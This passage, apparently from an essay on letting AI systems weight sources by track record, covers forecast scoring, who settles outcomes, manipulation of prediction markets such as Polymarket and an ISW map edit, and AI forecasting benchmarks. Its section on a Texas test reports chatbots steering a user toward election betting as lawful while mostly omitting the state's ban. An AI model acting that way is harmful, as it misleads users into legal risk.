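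Afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the differences were small on average.

The choice of reference group also matters a lot. Homeopaths could probably predict one another's opinions of homeopathy very well, even if those opinions were wrong. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by recruiting people who have done well on questions with known outcomes, so their method can't replace track records, only extend them to new questions.

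Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply a similar idea to markets. Traders give their probabilities one after another, and the market has a small chance of closing after each one. The last trader's probability is then used in place of the outcome, because that trader has seen everyone else's forecasts and so should be the best informed. The last few traders get a flat fee, and earlier ones earn more the closer they brought the forecast to the final one.

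This works only if enough traders with independent information come in between. In one of the paper's examples, a trader believes a claim has a 49% chance of being true, and the next trader, who knows very little, will set the final probability. If the first trader reports 49%, the second will say about the same, and the first trader's score will be −0.693 (closer to zero is better). If the first trader lies and says 99%, the second will believe it and say about the same, and the first trader's score will rise to −0.055, because the scoring rewards confident agreement even when a lie produced it. If enough independently informed traders came in between, they would bring the forecast back down, and lying would no longer improve the first trader's score.

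Srinivasan and colleagues prove this for traders who are fully rational, start with the same beliefs and have information that is independent once the truth is fixed. These assumptions would be hard to satisfy for acetaminophen and autism, because most traders would have read the same few studies. If those studies shared a flaw, it would probably mislead the final trader too. Srinivasan and colleagues report no trial with real traders and call for experiments.

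Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind. He called the evidence that they work "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Many are so complicated that people can't see how their answers affect their rewards, so the rewards are unlikely to make them more honest. He also advises against using the methods when the truth is available, because checking answers against it works better. An assistant could perhaps use them to find dissenters who deserve a closer look, but they are a poor basis for ranking sources.

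### Forecasts for decades ahead

The outcome of a forecast for 2060 will come too late to help anyone decide whom to believe in 2026. But researchers can score forecasts made decades ago. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also predicted which countries' borders would change. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

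| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Nuclear specialists did better than the others, but specialists in border disputes did not. As the forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Accuracy lasted longer where expertise had helped in the short run, which is some reason to use a source's short-range record as a guide to its long-range forecasts on the same subject.

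Even 25 years ahead, specialists remained good at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. Given a random pair with one of each, they would have assigned the higher probability to the country that went nuclear about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the other forecasters, according to a follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. The article suggests that the questions may have been relatively easy and the forecasters unusually good.

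The evidence is thin. The study had only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if Iran had also acquired the bomb, but disappeared when they recalculated them as if there had been a nuclear war. They acknowledge that the forecasters were rushed and used a crude scale, and they present the study mainly as a starting point for better ones.

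An assistant can also check whether a long-range forecast is consistent before the outcome is known. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year and each year is independent, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who says 1% for the next year and 1% for the next century has probably made a mistake.

Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to reward for accuracy because the catastrophe may leave nobody to score or pay the forecaster. Lehmann describes a manager who asks an adviser whether the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and will pay when the quarter ends. The adviser gets paid only if the firm survives, and so has a strong incentive to say that there is no risk. Similarly, someone who says that there is no chance of human extinction will have a perfect score whenever it is calculated, because extinction would leave nobody to calculate it.

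### Sources that never give a number

Economists and weather forecasters often make predictions with numbers and dates, but historians, nurses and judges seldom do. Advice like the FDA's letter on acetaminophen contains no forecast that an outcome could prove wrong. If an assistant trusted only sources it could score, it would favour people who talk like forecasters. GPT-3's quality filter made much the same mistake when it selected for a style of writing, whether or not the writer was reliable.

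A source also chooses which claims to make precise. A columnist might write "there is a 90% chance" when feeling sure and "this could well happen" the rest of the time. Scoring only the numerical claims would then make the columnist look more accurate than they are overall.

Long-range forecasts are especially prone to vague wording, according to an essay from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Even precise forecasts can become impossible to check if the data are secret or nobody reliably collects them anymore. The essay quotes a 1980 forecast that avoided both problems. It put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which anyone can compare with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion.

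Advocates of track records can reply that vagueness is evidence about a source. Someone who could have given a probability but said "might" has avoided the risk of being proved wrong, perhaps for good reason. How much this should count against them depends on what is normal in their field.

Suppose that 60% of reliable economists publish dated, numerical forecasts, compared with 30% of unreliable ones. If an economist publishes none, an AI system should multiply the odds that the economist is reliable by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Suppose also that only 2% of reliable historians and 1% of unreliable ones publish such forecasts. For a historian who publishes none, the system should multiply the odds by 0.98/0.99, which hardly changes them.

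An assistant should therefore trust the bank's economist a little less if the economist stops publishing forecasts after a bad year. It has no similar reason to trust the obstetricians' college less for never having put a probability on autism. It can compare the college's descriptions of what the studies found with the studies themselves.

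## Who decides whether a source was right

Even when a claim has an outcome, someone has to determine what that outcome was. For economic forecasts this is usually an official statistics agency, and for other claims it may be a court, a news agency or a research institute. An assistant that ranks sources by accuracy therefore still relies on institutions to establish which sources were right. A defender of credentials could object that this approach only makes the assistant's deference less visible.

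### One forecast from question to score

In May 2025, Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site run by the company Good Judgment, asked *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for November 2025?* (2025) and offered eight ranges as answers. The correct range would be the one containing the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official rate, as first released in FRED, an online database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. When forecasting closed, the crowd gave a 71% chance to a rate of at least 4.2% but below 4.5%, and 27% to anything higher.

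On 16 December the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the rate at 4.6%. If the question had been whether the rate would be 4.5% or more, the crowd's 27% forecast would have had a Brier score of (1 − 0.27)² = 0.53, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

People made choices at every step that led to that score. The site's staff picked the subject, the ranges and the resolution source. The bureau decided who counts as unemployed, surveyed households and adjusted the result for the season. FRED's staff republish the bureau's figure, and one of the site's administrators has to enter the answer. There can be even more steps, as when Good Judgment Open's *What will be the Canadian civilian unemployment rate for December 2025?* (2025) takes its answer from Trading Economics, a private data site, instead of directly from Statistics Canada.

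The choice between first and revised figures can decide who was right. With its next monthly report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics updated its seasonal adjustments for all of 2025, which lowered November's rate to 4.5%, according to Fox Business' *US economy added 50K jobs in December as unemployment rate declines*. Someone who had predicted at least 4.6% would be right by the first figure but not by the revised one. Had the revision lowered the rate to 4.4%, a rule that used revised data would have changed the crowd's score from 0.53 to 0.27² = 0.07. The same site uses such a rule in Good Judgment Open's *For which month will the US next report the civilian unemployment rate* (2025), which concerns a rate of 4.8% or higher and counts the bureau's first revision.

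Sometimes the figure is never published. The bureau couldn't calculate an unemployment rate for October 2025 because of a 43-day government shutdown, according to *Government cancels October jobs report because it can’t calculate unemployment* (Wiseman, 2025). Earlier that year, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner after a weak jobs report for July.

### How much trust a scorekeeper needs

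Trusting the bureau to record the unemployment rate doesn't require trusting its opinion on what the government should do about unemployment. The bureau publishes its method and applies it every month, and outsiders can compare the result with private payroll data and claims for unemployment benefits.

The scorekeeper doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose it records the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question at random, with probability e. A source that is really right with probability p will then appear to be right with probability

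p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e).

If e is 5%, a source that is right 80% of the time will appear right 77% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time will appear right 59% of the time. The better source still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18, so an assistant needs a somewhat longer record to detect it.

Errors that favour particular sources are worse than errors that affect all sources equally. If a government forced its statisticians to lower the reported unemployment rate by half a percentage point, whoever had predicted the interference would score best, and economists who had judged the labour market correctly would score worse. A score measures how well a source predicts what the resolution source will announce, which is the same as predicting the truth only if the announcement is true.

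If an assistant had used the CDC's web page to score claims about vaccines and autism, it would have had to start marking the paediatricians wrong on 19 November 2025, although nobody had discovered anything new. The CDC was a party to that dispute and had to judge a body of research, whereas the bureau was counting something and wasn't one of the forecasters.

So the objection limits the case for deferring to sources that have been accurate, but doesn't defeat it. A track record is most useful on questions that a scorekeeper with no stake in the answer can settle by measuring or counting.

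### A map that settled bets

An organization that judges outcomes can gain a stake in them when other people bet on its judgments. In November 2025, Polymarket users had put $1.3 million into a market on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The outcome depended on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. The rules of a sister market, copied in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21*, counted the town as captured if any part of one intersection was red on the map, even if Russia later lost control.

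On 15 November somebody at the institute coloured the intersection red, although there was no sign that Russian troops had reached it. The market paid out, and people who had bet on a Russian capture when it looked very unlikely made profits of up to 33,000%. The red marking was gone by the next morning.

In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute apologised for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", which it dated to the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time. But 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine’s Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket’s War Betting* puts the change before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, most of a day earlier. On 18 November the institute removed a researcher's name from its website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher had been fired, which the institute didn't confirm. These reports don't establish that the researcher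 had placed a bet.

The false advance was on the map for less than a day, so it is weak evidence about the institute's general accuracy. The market was vulnerable because it relied on one snapshot of one map. Requiring the advance to stay on the map for 48 hours, or a second map to show the same advance, would probably have prevented the payout. Either rule would delay settlement, and checking a second map would help little if both maps rely on the same reports from the front.

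The Institute for the Study of War's *Fair Use and Attribution Policy*, revised in January 2026, forbids anyone to use its maps for "markets and speculative markets". DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, has also objected to Polymarket's use of its data, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). By then Polymarket had nearly 100 live wagers on the war, with almost $100 million at stake. An AI company that scored war forecasts privately, with no money involved, would give mapmakers much less reason to cheat. But if it imported Polymarket's settled results to save effort, it would also import the false result that Myrnohrad had been captured.

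### Settling questions by vote

Most prediction-market companies, such as Kalshi, settle disputed questions themselves. Polymarket has mostly left them to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer.

Somebody proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, typically $750. If nobody objects within a set period, between two hours and two days, the proposal stands. Anyone who objects has to match the deposit, and the dispute can then go to a vote of the token holders, weighted by how many tokens each holds. Votes stay secret until polling ends, and those who voted with the minority pay a penalty, as DL News explains.

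Polymarket says 0.2% of its contracts end in a vote. Many challenges are also routine. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because somebody had proposed an answer too early.

The hard cases can involve a lot of money. In 2025 Polymarket users traded $242 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. On 24 June he went to a NATO event in a dark jacket and trousers that appeared to be made from the same cloth, which the BBC called a "black suit", according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. Somebody proposed "yes", others objected, and on 8 July the market settled as "no", with 93% of the voting power behind that answer.

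Everybody had seen the photographs, so the vote decided only what "suit" meant. UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit didn't count, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, so resolving the market to "no" was at least consistent. But a forecaster who had correctly predicted what Zelensky would wear could still have lost, and an assistant that used the result to judge forecasters would learn mainly who had guessed the voters' definition.

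The penalty for voting with the minority has the same weakness as the scores that reward agreement. A token holder who thinks it was a suit but expects the others to vote "no" does best by voting "no" too.

Voters can also profit from a wrong answer. Once the truth is clear, contracts on the losing side cost almost nothing. Someone could spend $20,000 on a million of them at two cents each and collect $1 million if the vote went the wrong way. UMA's defence is that buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than an attacker could gain, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Liu and colleagues checked this for about 3,000 disputed markets, using the money outstanding in each as a rough measure of the possible gain. In 24 of them, the possible gain exceeded the stake needed to control the vote. They also describe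 a $7 million market from March 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. It settled as "yes", although there was no deal.

The ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most Polymarket disputes, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. At least one voter had bet on the answer in more than 300 disputes over a year, nearly one in five. UMA's parent foundation replied that it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. One voter who regularly bet on disputes defended the practice, arguing that people with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

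Liu and colleagues propose a second, more trusted review that could take away the stakes of people who voted for a false answer. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help with an ambiguous question, which has no right answer to enforce. According to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026), Polymarket is rebuilding its system so that it can settle markets from sources other than UMA, and in October it tentatively planned to switch new markets over on 2 November 2026.

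Language models might help to judge disputes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models with web access 259 disputed markets, and the best model agreed with the final ruling on about 90%. But the test treats the ruling as correct, so a model that rejects a bad ruling is marked wrong. The models were also poor at predicting from a question's wording whether people would dispute it. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An assistant probably can't screen out every question that people will dispute, but it can drop a question from every source's record once a serious dispute begins.

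### Whose questions get scored

Somebody also has to think a question is worth asking. Of the 558 disputed Polymarket events that Wen and colleagues collected, 32% were about sport, 20% about politics and 17% about cryptocurrency. Disputed events may differ from the rest, but an exchange has an obvious reason to list whatever people want to bet on. A market on a ceasefire in Ukraine drew $44 million, while one on next month's cholera cases in a single Nigerian state would probably draw very little.

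Suppose a nurse in that state has correctly predicted several outbreaks. If no platform has questions about cholera there, or the only one that does is in a language the nurse doesn't read, the nurse will have no score. The group of people with scores can be narrow. Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, for example, were American men with postgraduate training.

The mix of questions can also decide who looks more accurate overall. Suppose a Washington analyst is right on 80% of questions about US politics and 60% of questions about African public health, while the nurse's figures are the reverse. If 90 of 100 questions are about US politics, the analyst will score 78% and the nurse 62%. If 90 are about African public health, the scores will be reversed. So social position can affect a track record through the choice of questions, much as it affects who gets a credential through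 university admissions.

Scoring each subject separately removes the distortion, but leaves only ten questions on public health. It takes about 64 to distinguish a source that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. Writing more questions costs little compared with opening a university, but each question still needs a source that settles the answer. If the local health ministry counts cholera cases late or badly, even a well-written question will produce a poor score. An assistant should at least not treat a missing score as a sign that the nurse is unreliable.

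### How sources can game their records

If popular assistants rewarded good records, some sources would try to manufacture them. The easiest way is to answer easy questions. A columnist who averages 0.20 on forty difficult questions could bring that average down to 0.08 by giving a 1% chance to each of sixty things that obviously won't happen. Comparing sources only on shared questions prevents this, but the columnist can still skip any shared question that looks risky. A tournament can require everyone to answer every question, or fill the gaps with the group's average forecast, but nobody can impose either rule on a newspaper.

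Sources can also delete their misses. Independent archives help if they save the page before it changes. A forecaster who needs to keep a prediction private for a while can publish a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short code computed from the text. If anyone later changes a word, the text will no longer match the hash. But someone could publish one hash for "yes" and another for "no", then reveal only the prediction that proved right. So the scorekeeper has to count a hashed prediction as a miss if the forecaster never reveals it.

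Opening 1,024 accounts to get one perfect record on ten questions is harder to stop. A $10 deposit for each account would raise the cost to $10,240, and identity checks could block it. Both would also keep out some honest people, such as a civil servant who can't safely forecast the government's failures under a real name. A better remedy is to ignore the record that brought an account to the assistant's attention and score only the account's later predictions. If the questions are coin tosses, the lucky account has one chance in 1,024 of getting the next ten right. But ten forecasts of Fed meetings would take more than a year to test.

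The most dangerous trick requires real skill, because the source must be honest and accurate for years before it uses its reputation to get one valuable lie believed. Suppose a source has been right on 95 of 100 questions. If we take that record at face value, its "yes" multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 19, enough to raise the claim's probability from 5% to 50%. When the lie is discovered, the record falls to 95 out of 101, but the next "yes" still multiplies the odds by almost 16, because a simple average gives the lie no more weight than any other error.

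Credentials are open to the same abuse, as the CDC's page on vaccines showed.

An assistant can limit the damage by capping how much any single source can change its confidence in a claim. If no source could multiply the odds by more than nine, the liar could raise the assistant's confidence from 5% to only 32%, and the assistant would need independent support to go further. It could also penalise errors more heavily when a lot of money or somebody's health depended on the answer, if it can find that out. But the cap would also limit the influence of an honest source who was right when everyone else was wrong, as Wegener was about continental drift.

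## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms as sources for chatbots

An AI company that wants its assistant to favour accurate sources can rely partly on prediction markets instead of scoring every source itself. Traders who are often right make money, which lets them place larger bets and gives them more influence over the price than traders who keep losing. The price is therefore a forecast that gives more weight to people with good records, much as Hanson hoped. Since 2025, several chatbots and AI search engines have begun to show these prices.

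### How prices reached the chatbots

The AI search engine Perplexity was an early user of prediction markets. It put Polymarket's probabilities beside its news summaries, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Forms News-Summary Partnership With Polymarket*. In March 2025 it added odds from Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, for the US college basketball tournaments. Neither Perplexity nor Kalshi paid the other, according to Axios' *Perplexity, Kalshi prediction market partner on March Madness* (2025).

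Elon Musk's companies made deals with both exchanges that summer. X named Polymarket its official partner and planned to bring market prices to chatbot users by combining Polymarket's data with comments from Grok and posts on X, according to MediaPost's *X Names Polymarket Its Official 'Prediction Market Partner'*. Kalshi built Grok into its site in July so that traders, whose bets set the prices, could ask it for data and headlines before betting, according to The Block's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI integrates with Kalshi, Paradigm-backed prediction market* (2025).

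Google followed on 6 November 2025, when product director Robert Dunnette announced in *Google Finance adds AI features for research, earnings and more* that people could type a question such as "What will GDP growth be for 2025?" into the search box and see current probabilities from Kalshi and Polymarket. He promised users "the wisdom of the crowds" but gave no figures on how often the markets had been right.

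OpenAI began showing Kalshi's odds in ChatGPT during the 2026 football World Cup. The *New York Times* broke the story in July, according to Dina's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (2026). The trade site DeFi Rate then searched for a semi-final between France and Spain and got a card that gave France a 59% chance of advancing, labelled "Source: Kalshi". DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results* quotes OpenAI's help page, which describes the odds as informational and says that users can't bet through ChatGPT.

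### A Texan asks where to bet

Chatbots also cite these exchanges on subjects that no announced deal covers. In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) tested free versions of Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok at Princeton University. They told each chatbot that they lived in Austin and wanted to put $100 on the Texas Senate race, then asked for the current odds and a place to bet. They ran the test ten times on each chatbot, with no stored history.

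In 48 of the 50 runs, the chatbot sent the user to a prediction market. In 37, it presented the market as a lawful way to bet, sometimes with a caveat. Betting on an election is a misdemeanour in Texas, and every chatbot mentioned the ban when the researchers asked about it directly in a separate conversation. Fewer than half of the answers to the Texan did. (The exchanges maintain that federal law overrides state bans, which some states dispute in court.)

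The Texan named no exchange, so the chatbots brought up Kalshi and Polymarket themselves. Each chatbot was run ten times, and there were only two exceptions in total, so every chatbot must have done so in at least eight runs. That includes Claude, although Prem and Kshirsagar don't list Anthropic among the exchanges' partners. Prediction markets have evidently become a default source of election odds for chatbots, whether or not the developer has a data deal with an exchange.

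The test can't show that the chatbots trusted the odds for their accuracy. A chatbot asked where to bet will name places that take bets, even if their odds are poor forecasts. To measure trust, researchers would have to ask only who is likely to win and record whether the chatbot cited a market, a poll or a forecasting platform.

### From a price to a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens. As with Hanson's rain coupons, people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. Traders who think the event is more likely than that have a reason to buy, and those who think it is less likely have a reason to sell, so the price moves until buying and selling balance.

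The price is only an approximate probability. As *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes, the economist Charles Manski showed that a price doesn't reveal traders' average belief. Suppose 100 traders each spend $100 on whichever side they consider underpriced. Sixty put the chance at 65% and forty put it at 10%. The market balances at a price of 60 cents, because the sixty can buy 10,000 "yes" contracts for $6,000 and the forty can buy 10,000 "no" contracts at 40 cents for $4,000. But the average belief is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 10% = 43%. If the sixty had said 95% and the forty 55%, the price would still be 60 cents, but the average belief would be 79%.

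Fees leave small pricing errors uncorrected. If a trade costs 2 cents per contract, a trader who is sure that the true chance is 60% can't profit while the price is between 58 and 62 cents. Long waits for payment can have the same effect. A contract on something that certainly won't happen within a year might sell for 3 cents. Betting against it means paying 97 cents now to receive $1 in a year, a return of about 3%, so a trader who can earn 4% in a savings account won't make the bet.

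Thin trading causes larger errors. If the best offer to buy is 5 cents and the best offer to sell is 25 cents, the latest trade could have been at either price. A chatbot that quotes the latest price as a probability will sound far more precise than the market is.

Prices can also err in a consistent direction. The best-known example is the favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes are overpriced and so return less on average than bets on likely ones. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 588 million Polymarket trades and finds that purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more gained just under 1 cent. If that loss rate were the same at every price below 10 cents, an outcome priced at 5 cents would have about a 4% chance of happening.

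However, the confidence interval for the 19-cent loss includes zero, and the result depends on how one groups the contracts. Cheap contracts lost 6% when every contract counted equally, but gained 4% when the researchers pooled related contracts, such as those on each candidate in one election, and counted every event equally. The bias appeared in politics and cryptocurrency but not in sport, and *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports the reverse bias in some baseball and hockey betting. Fees and tied-up cash don't fully explain the bias, since cheap contracts also lost money in markets without reported fees and in events where sellers needed less cash.

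Political prices in the middle of the range may need a much bigger correction. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Setting aside any general tilt towards "yes" or "no", Le's method turns a price p into the probability

p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b),

which is the formula the Good Judgment Project used to push its averages away from 50%, with b in place of 1.5. Past outcomes determine b. If b is 1, the price needs no correction, and if it is above 1, prices have been too close to 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi in the week before they closed, b was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents meant about 83%. The table applies the formula to a 70-cent contract in four subjects.

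| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days before closing | 2–7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Finance | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 73% | 76% |

These corrections are rough. On cautious assumptions, Le estimates that about half of the variation in b is noise. But political prices were also too close to 50% on Polymarket, so the bias probably isn't specific to one exchange.

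Correcting a market price can change a decision. The borrower choosing between fixing a loan today and waiting for the Fed's March meeting should wait only if the chance of a cut is above about 29%. If a contract on a March cut cost 30 cents on Kalshi, the borrower should wait according to the raw price. But finance contracts more than a month from closing have a b of 1.20, which corrects 30 cents to about 27%, so the borrower should fix the loan today. The choice matters little here, because waiting would gain about $20 on average if the chance were 30% and lose about $28 if it were 27%.

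### How accurate the prices are

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. They report that 93% of markets on PredictIt, a smaller exchange, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

However, Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed more niche markets, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and these were the least accurate, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025). After allowing for the type of question, Clinton and Huang found no significant difference between Kalshi and Polymarket, though PredictIt remained the most accurate. Markets with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type.

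How often the favourite won is also a poor measure of calibration. If a perfectly calibrated exchange listed only contracts whose favourite was priced at 67%, its favourites would win 67% of the time. Polymarket's low figure could therefore result from uncertain questions or bad prices.

Clinton and Huang's other evidence is harder to dismiss. The prices of a Trump win and a Harris win should add up to $1, because one of the two was going to win, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they didn't. If Trump costs 57 cents and Harris 40, anyone can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1, so a gap like that should attract traders and close quickly. The same contract also had different prices on different exchanges, so an assistant that quotes one exchange is picking one of several prices. Those prices often didn't move together from day to day.

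Markets have a better record against polls. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* cites a study by Berg and colleagues in which election markets beat polls over long horizons. UCLA Anderson Review points out that markets also respond to debates and economic news faster than polls can. But raw polls are fairly easy for a market to beat, because they measure how people would vote today and don't forecast the result. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) also describes poll estimates for 2016 and 2020 as largely imprecise.

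A forecasting platform is a fairer comparison for a prediction market. Just before the 2024 election, Metaculus and the statistician Nate Silver put Trump's chance at about 50%, while Polymarket and other real-money markets put it at about 60%. Scott Alexander shows in Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* that Trump's win was very weak evidence for the markets' figure, though many people concluded from it that the markets had been right. The win was only 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely if Polymarket's figure was correct as it was if Metaculus's was. Alexander had been 90% confident in Metaculus's figure, and the win should have lowered that to 88%. It would take about twelve such results in a row to lower it to 50%.

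### Fake trades, inside information and manipulation

An assistant might use trading volume to decide which prices to trust, but traders can fake volume by trading with themselves or with partners (wash trading). Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe screened out Polymarket accounts that traded mostly with very few others. These were 18% of accounts but spent only 4% of the money used for purchases. The screen also catches anyone who has made only one trade, so the figures don't show how much wash trading there was. Volume would be a weak guide even if all of it were real, given what Clinton and Huang found.

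Some traders have information that others can't get. In early 2026, Fortune reported that an anonymous Polymarket trader had made $400,000 betting on the downfall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which led to demands for answers in Washington. Fortune also reported that Democrats pressed the White House in November about prediction-market betting by its staff. Neither report establishes that an official traded on secret information.

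Defenders of markets reply that informed trading makes prices accurate. UCLA Anderson Review lists the ability to capture inside information among markets' advantages over polls. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite research that linked a small group of persistently skilled Polymarket traders to more accurate prices afterwards. The gain in accuracy can be large. If an insider's purchases raise a contract's price from 10 cents to 60 and the event happens, the Brier score of the market's forecast improves from 0.81 to 0.16.

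This is a good argument for someone who only reads the price. It is weaker for the market as a whole, because people who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading, which makes prices less reliable on questions where nobody has inside information. An official who bets on a secret military operation may also reveal it. Some insiders can also decide the outcome. A speechwriter who has bet that a candidate will say "tariff" can put the word in the speech, just as somebody at the Institute for the Study of War could colour an intersection red on its map.

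People may also move a price to influence those who see it. Andy Hall, a political scientist quoted in Good Authority, imagines a tied presidential election in 2028 in which one candidate's price suddenly surges. In his scenario, CNN reports the surge at length, and nobody can tell whether foreign money caused it.

Manipulating the price could be cheap in a thin market. Say a Senate candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and raising the price from 50 to 60 cents takes 10,000 contracts at an average of 55 cents. The candidate's supporters would pay $5,500 for contracts worth $5,000 on average, an expected loss of only $500. Every chatbot that quoted the new price would tell voters that the candidate was ahead. Hall doubts that manipulation is easy or that it would decide an election, and other traders can profit by selling at 60 cents, which limits how long the false price lasts. But a chatbot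 that quoted the price before traders corrected it would still give a wrong answer.

A prediction market can mislead even when nobody manipulates it. When President Trump was out of public view for several days around Labor Day in 2025, rumours spread that he was ill or dead. Kalshi's price for J. D. Vance becoming president by the end of the year rose to 15 cents, according to Fortune. A chatbot that quoted that price would have made the rumours seem better supported than they were.

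### When the assistant can forecast for itself

Language models are no longer poor forecasters, so the case for quoting a market is less obvious than it was. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won it before.

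Metaculus also directly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The best individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so choosing bots by their records helped much more than adding more bots.

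In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such tournament wins to exhibition results, but its author, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the systems are now close to human performance.

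The market is still useful to a chatbot that forecasts as well as the best humans. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting sites and markets, and entrants see the market price, or the site's own forecast, when they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used the benchmark's public data to check whether entrants improved on it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

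The institute also ran basic models, without search or other tools, on the same questions with and without the market price. The benchmark's index gives 50 points to a forecaster who always answers 50%, and higher scores are better.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |

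On questions like these, a plain model would have done best by repeating the market price. The superforecasters seem to have improved on the price somewhat, but only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The questions also left little room for improvement, since about half of them had prices within five points of 0 or 100%. Where a well-traded market exists, a chatbot without a specialised forecasting system should therefore start from the market price and depart from it only for a good reason.

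Most questions have no prediction market, because markets mostly cover questions that many people want to bet on. A model can still forecast whether one town's council will approve a bypass. It can also answer conditional questions, such as how likely the Fed is to cut rates if unemployment rises by a percentage point. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts consulted for the post thought that AI still trailed the top superforecasters on these.

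AI forecasters may also make it practical to weight human sources by their track records. Preseen, a new forecasting company, is trying to score news pundits' past predictions to decide which pundits its system should rely on, according to Hindustan Times.

### Models that trade on prices and cite them

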